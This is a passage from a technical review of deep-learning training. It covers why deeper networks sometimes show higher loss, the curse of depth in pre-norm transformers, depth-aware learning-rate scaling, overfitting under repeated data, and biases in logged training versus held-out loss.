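The equality fails if the text contains many duplicates, because a new batch may then repeat text from an old one. It also fails with dropout, which raises the loss during training but not during testing. A smoothed training curve is slightly too high while the model is improving, because it averages in the losses of earlier, worse weights.

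With the gap close to zero, the difference between a deep model and a shallow one reduces to

$$\text{test}_D-\text{test}_S\approx\text{train}_D-\text{train}_S.$$

If the deeper model has a higher loss, memorising a small sample can't be the main reason. The remaining candidates are optimisation failure, limited capacity and too little training. The last of these is easy to miss because it leaves no gap. In the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens has a loss of about

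$$L=L_0+\frac{c_N}{N^{\alpha_N}}+\frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}}.$$

The final term, the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens, raises training and held-out loss equally. Researchers often aim for about 20 tokens per weight. A model with twice the layers has roughly twice the weights, so on the same text it gets about half as many tokens per weight.

Nakkiran and colleagues had to generate millions of images to create this situation for their fresh-data runs, but it has been normal for language models.

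### The curse of depth

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has two residual blocks. An attention block lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. In the common "pre-norm" design, each block computes

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+F\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell)\big),$$

where LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a position's list of numbers to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The running sum $x$ is called the residual stream.

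In the residual networks without normalisation that Hongyi Zhang and colleagues studied, variance doubled at every block. Pre-norm slows this growth because every block receives an input of standard size and so adds an output of roughly constant size. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the slower growth by assuming that the layers add independent vectors of length 1, so the sum after $L$ layers has a length of about $\sqrt L$. After 100 layers its length is 10, and one more vector changes its direction by only about 6 degrees. A late layer would need a much larger output to change the sum's direction as much as the first layers did.

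Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this growth makes the later layers of current models nearly useless. The derivative of a pre-norm block is the identity matrix plus a term that shrinks as the variance $\sigma_\ell^2$ of the stream grows. Under simplifying assumptions about the weights and signals, each layer can multiply the gradient by at most

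$$1+\frac{A}{\sigma_\ell}+\frac{B}{\sigma_\ell^2},$$

with constants $A$ and $B$. If the variance grows exponentially, these factors approach 1 so fast that their product stays bounded at any depth. Training is then stable, but the late layers do almost nothing to their input. Exponential growth is only the upper limit in this theory, and the lower limit is linear growth. The more direct evidence is that the measured derivatives in LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, came closer to the identity in later layers.

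As a remedy, Sun and colleagues multiply the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt\ell$, so layer 64 receives an input one-eighth the usual size. In their experiments, this slowed the growth of variance and lowered the loss of models with 130 million to 7 billion weights.

It is less clear why the remedy works. In the simple model of independent vectors, layer 64 normally adds a vector about 13% as long as the existing sum. If the layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the remedy shortens the new vector more than it shortens the existing sum, and the ratio falls to about 6%. Any gain in the use of late layers must therefore come from how the weights change during training.

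### Finding layers that do little

Idle layers need not raise the loss. By the copying argument, a deep model whose extra layers pass on their input unchanged does exactly as well as the shallower model inside it. A loss curve can't distinguish that model from a shallow one, so researchers have to intervene on the trained layers:

- They remove one layer at a time and measure how much performance falls.
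- They skip one layer and measure how much the outputs of all later layers change.
- They swap two layers. If the loss is $\mathcal L$ before the swap and $\mathcal L'$ after it, the score is $|\mathcal L-\mathcal L'|/\mathcal L$. A score near zero suggests that the two layers are interchangeable.
- They replace a layer with the linear function that best imitates it. If the loss hardly changes, the layer was doing little that a single matrix could not do.

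Sun and colleagues removed single layers from several open models and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Removing a layer after the 18th often had little effect. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalises after each addition ("post-norm"), removing late layers did much more harm than removing early ones. BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so they also trained two 130-million-weight models that differed only in where they normalised, and found the same contrast.

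Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, show how loss can fall even when some layers are idle. They trained pre-norm models of four depths, tuning the learning rate at each depth and keeping the other settings fixed. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with a linear function raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
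|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.9 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.7 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Perplexity | 13.72 | 13.65 | 13.53 | 13.47 |
| Effective / other layers | 12 / 0 | 13 / 3 | 15 / 9 | 18 / 14 |

The 32-layer model was the best of the four even though 14 of its layers failed the test, so the loss alone would not reveal any problem with depth.

The counts are approximate. The paper's text gives the effective share of the 12-layer model as 75%, whereas the table implies 100%. The threshold is also very high. A perplexity of 13.47 is a loss of 2.60 nats, so a layer must contribute about 0.26 nats to pass. Going from 12 to 32 layers lowered the loss by only 0.018 nats, so a layer could account for all of that improvement and still fail the test.

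The number of effective layers also depends heavily on the definition. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) examined Qwen-2.5 models with up to 32 billion weights. One measure of effective depth is the layer where outputs stop cancelling what is in the residual stream and start reinforcing it. In the largest base model, which has 64 layers, this was layer 43 on a test of everyday language understanding. Another measure, the layer where the most likely next tokens begin to match the model's final choices, gave 61. By the first measure, mostly between 58% and 73% of layers were effective in base models of all sizes, so larger models had more of both effective and ineffective layers.

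A layer that can be removed without hurting performance may still have been useful during training, because neighbouring layers may compute something similar and compensate for its loss. The effect of removing a layer can also depend on the task, as Srivastava and colleagues had found when they disabled layers of their highway networks.

Models with the same loss can differ in how they use their layers and in what they can do. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, compared an ordinary model of 1.7 billion weights with one that started shallow and gained copies of its middle layers during training. Both had a held-out loss of 1.96, but the grown model scored 18.6% on mathematical word problems, while the ordinary model scored 13.8%. On a set of simple reasoning tasks, they scored 47.3% and 34.8% respectively. When the researchers read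 out answers from intermediate layers on one of these tasks, the ordinary model's accuracy was already near its final level at layer 18, while the grown model's accuracy kept improving until the last layer.

Kapl and colleagues also tested the $1/\sqrt\ell$ correction and found that it did not increase the use of late layers; the corrected model reached its best accuracy at an even earlier layer than the ordinary one. Sun and colleagues warn that their correction works less well with a common scheme that shrinks some starting weights, so a difference in set-up may explain the disagreement.

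### A claimed critical depth

Fahim and Karim claim that adding layers to a transformer raises its loss beyond a critical depth, which grows with width $W$ as $W^{0.44}$. They attribute the rise to gradients that decay on their way back to the first layers. In their clearest test, they kept the width at 512, trained each model on 6.4 billion tokens and changed only the number of layers.

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
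|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats) | 3.945 | 3.793 | 3.543 | 3.473 | 3.435 | 3.468 | 3.441 |

The 24-layer model did 0.033 nats worse than the 16-layer one. A pre-norm layer copies its input if its output weights are zero, so the deeper model could have matched the shallower one. It was also trained on about 50 tokens per weight, which is ample by the usual standard. If the difference is real, it is a failure of optimisation.

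The 0.033-nat gap may not be real. Fahim and Karim trained each model only once, and their 32-layer model almost matched the 16-layer one. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found standard deviations of up to 0.016 nats between random seeds in other small language models. With a standard deviation of 0.016, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.023, so a gap of 0.033 could easily arise by chance. Fahim and Karim also found that a two-layer model of width 1,536 did 0.016 nats worse than one of width 1,024, a difference too small to show that width is harmful.

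They also used a learning rate of 0.0003 at every depth. The 24-layer model may simply have needed a different one.

Fahim and Karim fitted the exponent of 0.44 to the decay of gradients after 1,000 training steps, halfway through learning-rate warm-up, and not to these losses. Their fit, $2.06\,W^{0.44}$, gives 32 layers at width 512, twice the depth at which they found the lowest loss. To match the losses, they use a different formula, $2.43\ln W$, which gives 15 layers.

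The choice of formula matters for large models. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, but by the logarithmic formula it should have had about 23. Fahim and Karim suggest on this basis that several well-known models are about four to five times too deep. The power law they fitted to the gradients gives about 130 layers, by which GPT-3 is not too deep.

The differences were larger in models with billions of weights. A 64-layer model had a loss of 2.417, compared with 2.298 for a 32-layer one, and this gap of 0.12 nats is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 64-layer model had a width of 2,816 instead of 4,096, and about 7% fewer weights. It can't reproduce the wider model's layers, so limited capacity could explain some of its higher loss.

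### Up to 512 layers with tuned learning rates

Srivastava and Kanan avoided two of these problems by fixing the width at 128 and tuning the learning rate separately at each depth. They trained models of 48 to 512 layers on 2.6 billion tokens, using six methods to control the size of the signals. They also ran the comparison at a single learning rate of 0.001, with two seeds for models of up to 384 layers.

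The effect of adding layers depended on the method. Post-norm models trained successfully at up to 256 layers with a well-chosen learning rate, but they did much worse at 384 and failed at every rate at 512. With the $1/\sqrt\ell$ correction, or with a method that normalises both the input and the output of each block, the loss rose beyond 96 layers even after tuning. At the shared learning rate, ordinary pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. DeepNet, a design for very deep transformers, improved with each increase in depth but had a higher loss than the team's own method, LayerRoPE.

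LayerRoPE replaces the separate normalisation gains of each layer with one shared list of gains. At both the input and the output of each block, it rotates this list and multiplies it by a factor of the form $e^{\alpha}(\ell+1)^{\beta}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned. The exponent $\beta$ starts at −0.5, which nearly gives the $1/\sqrt\ell$ correction, but training can change it. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every depth, and its loss fell almost steadily as depth increased to 512 layers.

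These results are hard to reconcile with a critical depth that depends only on width. At width 128, Fahim and Karim's formulas give a critical depth of 12 or 17 layers, yet pre-norm models kept improving as depth increased to 256 layers.

They also complicate the explanation of the curse of depth. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the variance of the residual stream ended up four times as large with LayerRoPE as with ordinary pre-norm, and 14 times as large as with the $1/\sqrt\ell$ correction. Large variance is evidently not harmful in itself if each block can rescale what it takes from the stream and what it adds to it. The correction still helped at ordinary depths. In a 32-layer model with 6.7 billion weights, it lowered the loss from 2.545 to 2.464, though the researchers did not tune the learning rate at that size.

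### Loss that falls in inverse proportion to depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, reach a different conclusion, that extra layers keep lowering the loss but by less and less. They split the model-size term of the Chinchilla law into one term for width $m$ and another for depth $\ell$:

$$L=L_0+\frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}}+\frac{c_\ell}{\ell^{\alpha_\ell}}+\frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}}.$$

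They fitted this to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models and found $\alpha_\ell=1.2\pm0.3$, which is consistent with a term inversely proportional to depth. Doubling the number of layers would then halve that term, so going from 12 to 24 layers would lower the loss twice as much as going from 24 to 48. A loss curve that flattens as depth increases is therefore not enough to show failure.

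Their explanation is that most layers make similar, slightly wrong adjustments whose errors partly cancel. If $\ell$ layers each contribute an independent error of size $1/\ell$, the total error is about $1/\sqrt\ell$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the added loss is about $1/\ell$. In real language models, they found that the average change per layer shrank roughly as $1/\ell$ and that neighbouring layers' changes were only weakly related. This would also explain why removing or swapping a single layer often does little harm.

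Liu and colleagues fitted a formula with seven constants to the Chinchilla models, which differ in width, depth and data at the same time, so the fit isn't a controlled test of depth in language models. The formula also can't represent a critical depth, because with positive constants each of its terms can only fall as its variable grows.

The table compares what each study held fixed.

| Study | Depth | Held fixed | Learning rate | Effect of depth on loss |
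|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim, smaller models | 2 to 32 layers | Width of 512, data | Same at every depth | Lowest at 16 layers |
| Fahim and Karim, larger models | 12 to 80 layers | Approximate number of weights | Same at every depth | Lowest at 24 to 40 layers |
| Srivastava and Kanan | 48 to 512 layers | Width of 128, data | Tuned at every depth | Depends on normalisation |
| Muhtar and colleagues | 12 to 32 layers | All other settings | Tuned at every depth | Falls throughout |
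| Liu and colleagues | As in the Chinchilla models | Nothing | As in the original runs | Fitted depth term falls roughly as 1/depth |

The copying argument can rule out limited capacity only in the studies that fixed the width. In the two of these studies that tuned the learning rate, pre-norm models kept improving well past 16 layers.

### Learning rates that carry over to deeper models

Tuning every depth separately is too expensive for large models. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, offer a way to tune a shallow model and reuse its settings in a deep one. They write a transformer with $L$ layers as

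$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+L^{-\alpha}F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

and compare $\alpha=1$, which they call CompleteP, with $\alpha=0.5$ and with two methods that don't rescale the blocks for depth.

Each block should contribute about $1/L$ of the change that one training step makes, as in Hongyi Zhang and colleagues' residual networks. Both values of $\alpha$ can achieve this if the learning rate is proportional to $L^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha=1$, the learning rate is the same for networks of every depth.

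The two values differ in what kind of change remains. Take a block that multiplies its input by two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. When both weights change by an amount of order $L^{\alpha-1}$, the block's contribution changes by

$$\underbrace{L^{-\alpha}\cdot L^{\alpha-1}}_{\text{one weight changes}}=L^{-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{L^{-\alpha}\cdot L^{2(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{both change together}}=L^{\alpha-2}.$$

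With $\alpha=0.5$, the second part is $\sqrt L$ times smaller than the first, or ten times smaller in a 100-layer model. Each block then learns almost as if it were linear in its weights, so a deep model trains differently from the shallow one whose settings it uses. The ratio between the two parts is the same at every depth when $\alpha=1$.

Dey and colleagues trained models of 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. CompleteP was the only method that kept the best learning rate about the same across depths, and the only one with which deeper models consistently reached a lower loss using the settings tuned for two layers.

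They also measured how much poor settings can exaggerate the disadvantage of depth. The next table compares two models with about 1.5 billion weights each, not counting the weights that convert tokens to and from numbers. The older method, µP, keeps the best learning rate stable when width changes but not when depth does.

| Method | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
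| µP | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

CompleteP removed almost half of the deep model's disadvantage, so that part must have come from the training procedure. The remaining 0.044 nats could come from the limited capacity of such narrow layers, or from settings that were still not ideal.

Dey and colleagues argue that this problem affected earlier research. Engineers have often made models about 100 times as wide as they are deep, following a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues that did not adjust its training for depth. In the new experiments on models with 1.5 billion weights, a width-to-depth ratio of about 12 was enough to come within 1% of the best loss with CompleteP, whereas µP needed at least 39.

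### Overfitting returns when text repeats

Single-pass training needs a constant supply of new text, but good text may not become available as fast as the computing power to train on it. Once a model is trained on the same text again, its training loss no longer estimates its loss on new text, and the gap between training and test loss returns.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained transformers repeatedly on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Training loss kept falling, but validation loss reached its minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Larger models reached the minimum in fewer epochs. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found much the same in models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. Their validation loss began to rise later when there was more unique text, and sooner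 when the model was larger.

These results are about model size, not depth alone, but adding layers usually makes a model larger. After 12 epochs, a deep model's validation loss might be past its minimum while a shallow model's is still falling. The deep model would then have a higher validation loss and a lower training loss, the classic pattern of overfitting, even if its minimum validation loss had been lower than any the shallow model could reach.

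*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) measures how much repeating data raises the loss. It fits the Chinchilla law to single-pass runs, then uses it to predict the loss of a longer run in which every token is new. The gap between the actual and predicted loss grew with the number of repetitions, and it grew faster for larger models and smaller datasets. The method resembles Nakkiran and colleagues' bootstrap error, but it uses a formula instead of a run on fresh data, so the result depends on how well the formula extrapolates.

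*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) models training loss and the gap separately, as two power laws, for runs that repeat a small specialised collection of text. In simplified form, after an amount of training $t$,

$$\text{test loss}\approx\underbrace{a\,t^{-p}}_{\text{training loss}}+\underbrace{b\,t^{\,q}}_{\text{gap}}.$$

The first term dominates at the start and the second later on, so test loss falls and then rises.

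The number of worthwhile repetitions also depends on the size of the dataset. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) measures how much new text a single pass would need to match several passes over a smaller dataset. For the first few epochs, a repeated token was worth almost as much as a new one, and larger datasets could be repeated for more epochs before the value of repetition fell. Yang, Miao and Bordelon found that the best number of epochs varied relatively little with dataset size, but they measured when validation loss starts to rise, which can happen long after repeated text has become less useful than new text.

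They also tested how much of the rise comes from chance differences between models. They trained several models independently on the same text and averaged their scores for each possible next token. For squared error, the expected loss of an average of $k$ models is

$$C_{\text{cross}}+\frac{C_{\text{self}}-C_{\text{cross}}}{k},$$

where $C_{\text{self}}$ is the expected squared error of one model and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. If these are 0.50 and 0.30, an average of four models has a loss of 0.35. Averaging removes errors that differ between models, but not those they share because they learned from the same text.

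In the language models, averaging reduced the late rise in validation loss and moved the minimum to a later epoch. Four models together had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model twice as wide, for the same computation. A good part of the late rise therefore came from errors that varied between training runs, not from every model learning the same false patterns in the text.

### Reinforcement learning without a fixed training set

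In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions, such as moves in a video game, and learns from the rewards. Its training examples come from its own actions, so they change whenever its behaviour does. A deep network and a shallow one learning the same game therefore soon train on different data.

The right answers change as well. Many agents learn to estimate the value $V(s)$ of a situation $s$, meaning the total future reward they can expect from it. After an action that brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new situation $s'$, the network adjusts its weights to reduce the error

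$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The target $r+\gamma V(s')$ contains the network's own estimate. In a game where rewards are rare, a network that gives every situation a value of zero has an error of zero at almost every step, although it has learned nothing. A better agent may have a higher loss because it reaches unfamiliar parts of the game. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence of a good fit, and researchers usually compare agents by the rewards they collect.

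Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had to explain why deeper networks collected far less reward in Atari video games without a useful pair of loss curves. They looked inside the networks instead. As they added fully connected layers, they found:

- smaller gradients;
- more dormant units, whose output was close to zero for every input in a batch;
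- a lower effective rank in the last hidden layer, meaning that its outputs varied in fewer independent directions;
- a loss surface with almost no curvature.

All of these signs fit a network that has stopped learning, but they could as easily be effects of the failure as causes. Low curvature is especially ambiguous, because a network whose units are mostly dormant will have a flat loss surface whatever first went wrong.

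A control experiment on CIFAR-10 helped to isolate the effect of changing targets. With fixed labels, shallow and deep networks both fitted the images well, and their gradients stayed healthy. When the researchers shuffled the training labels at intervals during training, shallow networks partly recovered after the shuffles, while deep ones collapsed and their gradients shrank. Depth alone was therefore not enough to cause the failure.

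The strongest evidence comes from two fixes. In one, the researchers sent the output of the convolutional layers directly to every later layer, which gave gradients a short path back. In the other, they replaced only the optimiser, with one that uses curvature estimates, similar to the K-FAC method that Martens and colleagues had used on plain image networks. Either fix prevented the collapse in deep networks. The second left the architecture unchanged, so limited capacity can't explain the original failure.

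With supervised learning, one could calculate a minimum shortfall from the two training losses. That isn't possible here, because an agent that learns better also plays differently and so gets different training data. Some of the improvement may come from better data, but the change of optimiser would still have started the process.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues then combined both repairs and tested them on 57 Atari games with three random seeds. The repaired agent did better than the original in 90% of the games, with a median improvement of 83%.

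## Recording curves that can be compared

In ordinary classification, unlike reinforcement learning, an engineer has both a training and a held-out loss curve, but most training programs compute them differently. They measure held-out loss on unaltered examples with fixed weights, whereas the logged training loss is computed during training and includes the effects of random disturbances and added penalties. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't give the generalisation gap. Even with accurate curves, comparing networks of different depths is unfair if one had a better learning rate, a longer run or more attempts.

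### Why logged training loss is often too high

Dropout raises the logged training loss. During training it switches off each unit with probability $p$ and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by $1/(1-p)$. This keeps the average output the same but raises the average loss, because an unlucky draw of units adds more to the loss than a lucky one removes. Dropout does nothing in evaluation mode, which programs use for held-out data.

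Suppose two hidden units each add 1 to the margin of a two-class network. Without dropout, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.127. With $p=0.5$, both units survive a quarter of the time and give a margin of 4. One survives half the time, for a margin of 2, and neither survives a quarter of the time, for a margin of 0. The average loss is

$$\tfrac14(0.018)+\tfrac12(0.127)+\tfrac14(0.693)=0.241.$$

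The loss has almost doubled with the same weights. In a forum thread, *Dropout- changing between training mode and eval mode*, a PyTorch user described a similar result after adding dropout with $p=0.5$. Training loss was consistently about twice validation loss. A deep network often has more dropout layers than a shallow one, so dropout can make it look harder to train than it is.

Data augmentation has a similar effect. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) follows the usual practice of flipping images at random in training but not in validation or testing. The training loss is then measured on altered images, which are usually harder. In *MRD-LiNet* (2025), a study of drought stress in plants, training accuracy was about 99% and validation accuracy about 95% without augmentation. With augmentation, both stayed above 90% and close together, and the paper concludes that generalisation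 improved. But the gap narrowed at least partly because training accuracy fell, and some of that fall may come from measuring it on harder images.

In *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026), more dropout narrowed the gap between training and validation accuracy but never raised the best validation accuracy above that of the network without dropout.

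Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the right class and spreads the difference over all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the others. A network that matches them exactly still has a loss of

$$-0.91\ln0.91-9\times0.01\ln0.01\approx0.50.$$

On ordinary labels, the same predictions have a loss of only 0.09. A training curve that flattens at 0.50 could therefore look like a failure to fit the data even though the fit is as good as possible. This minimum is the same at every depth, so it distorts the gap between training and test loss more than it distorts the comparison between two networks trained with the same smoothing.

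A weight penalty causes more trouble when the networks differ in depth. Suppose the program adds 0.0001 times the sum of the squared weights to the logged loss. A rectifier layer of width 100 has 10,000 weights, and if they start with a variance of 0.02, they add about 0.02 to the logged loss. Ten extra layers would raise it by about 0.2 even if both networks made identical predictions, so the deep network would appear to suffer from optimisation failure. Some optimisers, such as AdamW, shrink the weights directly, so the logged loss contains no penalty.

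The FAQ for the software library Keras lists dropout and weight penalties as reasons why training loss can be much higher than test loss. The displayed training loss is also, according to the FAQ, an average over an epoch, during which the weights keep changing, whereas test loss uses the weights at the end. If training loss falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.20 during an epoch, the log shows 0.25. The textbook *Physics-based Deep Learning* (2021) gives this explanation for a validation curve that lies below its training curve. The averaging also helps explain why re-evaluating the training examples can give a different loss from the last logged one, which mgilson (2017) asked about in *evaluating on training data gives different loss*. The bias is about half of the epoch's fall in loss, so it can make a fast-improving network look worse early on but rarely matters once the curves are flat.

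Together these effects can push the logged training loss above the held-out loss. In the example with two hidden units, suppose each unit adds 1 to the margin on every training example but only 0.9 on every held-out example. Dropout adds 0.114 to the logged training loss, and we can assume that a weight penalty adds another 0.030 and averaging over the epoch adds 0.020.

| Measurement | Training loss | Held-out loss | Gap |
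|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 0.291 | 0.153 | −0.138 |
| Both in evaluation mode, without the penalty | 0.127 | 0.153 | 0.026 |

### Batch normalisation in training and evaluation

Batch normalisation can distort the held-out curve too. In training mode, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch. In evaluation mode, it uses fixed estimates for the whole training set, usually running averages that the program updates at every step:

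$$\mu_{\text{running}}\leftarrow\lambda\,\mu_{\text{running}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}.$$

When the weights change quickly, these averages lag behind, because they still contain values from older weights.

Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, measured the effect in a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet in batches of 8,192. After 30 epochs, its validation error was 52.8% with running averages. Recalculating the means and variances from training images, with the weights held fixed, lowered the error to 39.4%, so outdated averages had added 13 points to the apparent gap. By epoch 100 the problem had almost disappeared, with an error of 24.0% using running averages and 23.7% using recalculated statistics.

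Small batches cause more lasting trouble. When Wu and Johnson normalised over only two images at a time, the final validation error was 35.5% with running averages and 32.0% with recalculated ones. To find out how much of the rest came from the change of mode, they measured error in three ways:

- on unaugmented training images, with batch statistics;
- on validation images, with batch statistics;
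- on validation images, with statistics for the whole training set.

The first two measurements differ only because of the new images, and the last two only because of the change of mode. Changing the mode raised validation error by about 6.5 points with two-image batches but lowered it slightly with larger batches.

Wu and Johnson also found that errors from small batches can build up through successive normalisation layers. A deep network may therefore show a larger false gap than a shallow one, and an engineer could mistake that gap for overfitting.

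### Measuring both losses in the same way

Re-evaluating saved networks removes most of these biases:

1. Choose a fixed random sample of training examples, about as large as the held-out set, and leave it in the training set.
2. Save the weights at regular intervals during training.
3. For each saved network, hold the weights fixed and recalculate any batch-normalisation statistics from training images.
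4. In evaluation mode, calculate the same loss on the training sample and the held-out set, without augmentation, label smoothing or weight penalties.

Without the third step, evaluation mode would apply outdated statistics to the training sample as well, so both losses would be too high and the network might seem not to have fitted its training set. Wu and Johnson found that 1,000 to 10,000 images were enough for the recalculation and estimated that doing it once per epoch would add about 0.5% to the computation needed to train on ImageNet. Training images with their usual augmentation are the best choice. When Wu and Johnson used unaugmented validation images instead, error rose from 23.4% to 23.8%.

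*Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) proposes automatic checks for two of these problems. One looks for a change in the network's behaviour when it switches from training to evaluation mode. The other compares networks trained with and without augmentation on a sample of validation data, to find augmentation that alters the images too much.

An engineer who wants to know why a network performs badly needs both its training loss and its test loss. *Physics-based Deep Learning* tells readers never to evaluate a network with training data, which is good advice for judging how well the network will perform.

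The original training objective, including any penalties and smoothing, is still worth recording. If a deep network has a higher re-evaluated loss than a shallow one but a lower value of this objective, regularisation may explain the deep network's poor fit.

### A learning rate chosen for the shallow network

Engineers often tune the learning rate on a shallow network, which is cheaper to train, and reuse it for a deep one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, derived a rule for adjusting it from depth $L_0$ to depth $L$:

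$$\eta(L)=\eta(L_0)\left(\frac{L}{L_0}\right)^{-3/2}.$$

Under this rule, a network four times as deep would need a learning rate one-eighth as large. Tests of the rule covered convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, using three image collections. Each test tried many rates at each depth and kept the one with the lowest training loss after one epoch. The fitted exponents ranged from −1.18 to −1.57, so the best rate fell substantially with depth in every case. In a further test on vision transformers, reusing the rate from one depth at other depths typically missed the best rate by a factor of 2.1. Applying the rule reduced this to 1.1 and gave a lower loss at six of seven new depths. These measurements cover only the start of training, so the best rate for a full run may follow a different rule.

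*On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) also found that the best learning rate changes with depth in standard residual designs. Scaling the blocks down in proportion to depth largely prevented this, much as CompleteP does in transformers.

An unsuitable learning rate can reverse a conclusion about depth. When Li and colleagues trained a 56-layer plain network, lowering the learning rate removed most of the optimisation failure without any change to the layers.

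Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Architecture-aware Scaling of Hyperparameters*, found a similar problem in NAS-Bench-201, a public table of results for 15,625 small image networks that were all trained with the same settings. They retrained a random sample with learning rates and starting weights adjusted to each network's depth and connections. Average test accuracy rose by 0.44 points on CIFAR-10, 1.24 on CIFAR-100 and 2.09 on a reduced version of ImageNet. The ranking changed considerably, especially among the best networks, and the differences between networks shrank.

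A badly chosen learning rate can also produce the usual signs of overfitting. In *A Disciplined Approach to Neural Network Hyper-Parameters*, Smith (2018) slowly raised the rate during short training runs. In a 56-layer residual network, test loss rose while the rate was between 0.01 and 0.04, then fell again at higher rates. In a three-layer network, test loss rose sharply near a rate of 0.005 because training became unstable. These runs don't isolate the effect of the rate, since it increased along with training time, but they are a good reason to try other rates before blaming a network's size for a rising test loss.

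The amount of tuning also matters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimisers for language models and found that researchers had often tuned the standard one poorly. In a widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made training up to twice as fast. Other researchers had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times for new optimisers, but none exceeded 1.4 times against a well-tuned baseline. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) found that searching over more settings reversed or eliminated published differences between optimisers.

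These two studies compared optimisers rather than depths, but the same bias arises whenever one side gets more tuning. A fair comparison gives each depth the same number of trials, over a range of learning rates wide enough to include the best one for that depth. If the best rate tried is at the edge of the range, the search should continue past that edge.

### Equal steps or equal computation

If a deep network needs three times as much computation per step as a shallow one, it uses three times as much in total when both train for the same number of steps. If both are given the same total computation instead, the deep network completes only a third as many steps, so a higher training loss may just mean that it has not trained for long enough.

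*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of networks that classify jets of particles, recommends comparing designs under a fixed budget, each with its own best size, shape and training settings. The ranking may depend on whether the budget is measured in arithmetic operations, processor time or training examples. In the study's measurements, deeper networks took more processor time for the same number of operations. Equal budgets are sensible for choosing which network to use, but training both networks until their re-evaluated training losses have almost stopped falling is better for finding out why the deep one does worse.

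The way researchers measure model size can create a difference between the results of varying depth and varying width. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), the best model size for a given amount of computation seemed much smaller when the researchers varied depth than when they varied width. They traced this to a layer they had left out of the depth calculations. That layer would have accounted for 16% to 90% of the weights but at most 2% of the operations. When they measured size by operations instead of weights, the two sets of results became much more similar.

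### Readings taken before the learning rate falls

Many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. A high rate keeps the weights moving around a low point in the loss, and a lower rate lets them settle. This can reduce the loss more for one network than for another. For instance, a deep network might have a training loss of 0.50 and a shallow one 0.45 before the rate falls, but by the end of training the deep network might be at 0.20 and the shallow one at 0.25.

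Wen and colleagues saw such reversals between optimisers, whose loss curves sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell. They recommend comparing only the final results. *How to scale your HEP ML models* adds that the loss partway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a run tuned to end at that point. A fair comparison of two training lengths therefore requires a separate, complete run for each. Early stopping can cause the same problem if it ends one network's run before the learning rate has fallen.

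### Single runs and repeated tests

The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary. If one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between the averages of $n$ runs at each depth has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For a difference $d$ to be at least twice as large, the experiment needs

$$n\ge\frac{8s^2}{d^2}.$$

If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, as they did for Kaiming He and colleagues' 110-layer residual network, detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two depths would take about six runs at each depth.

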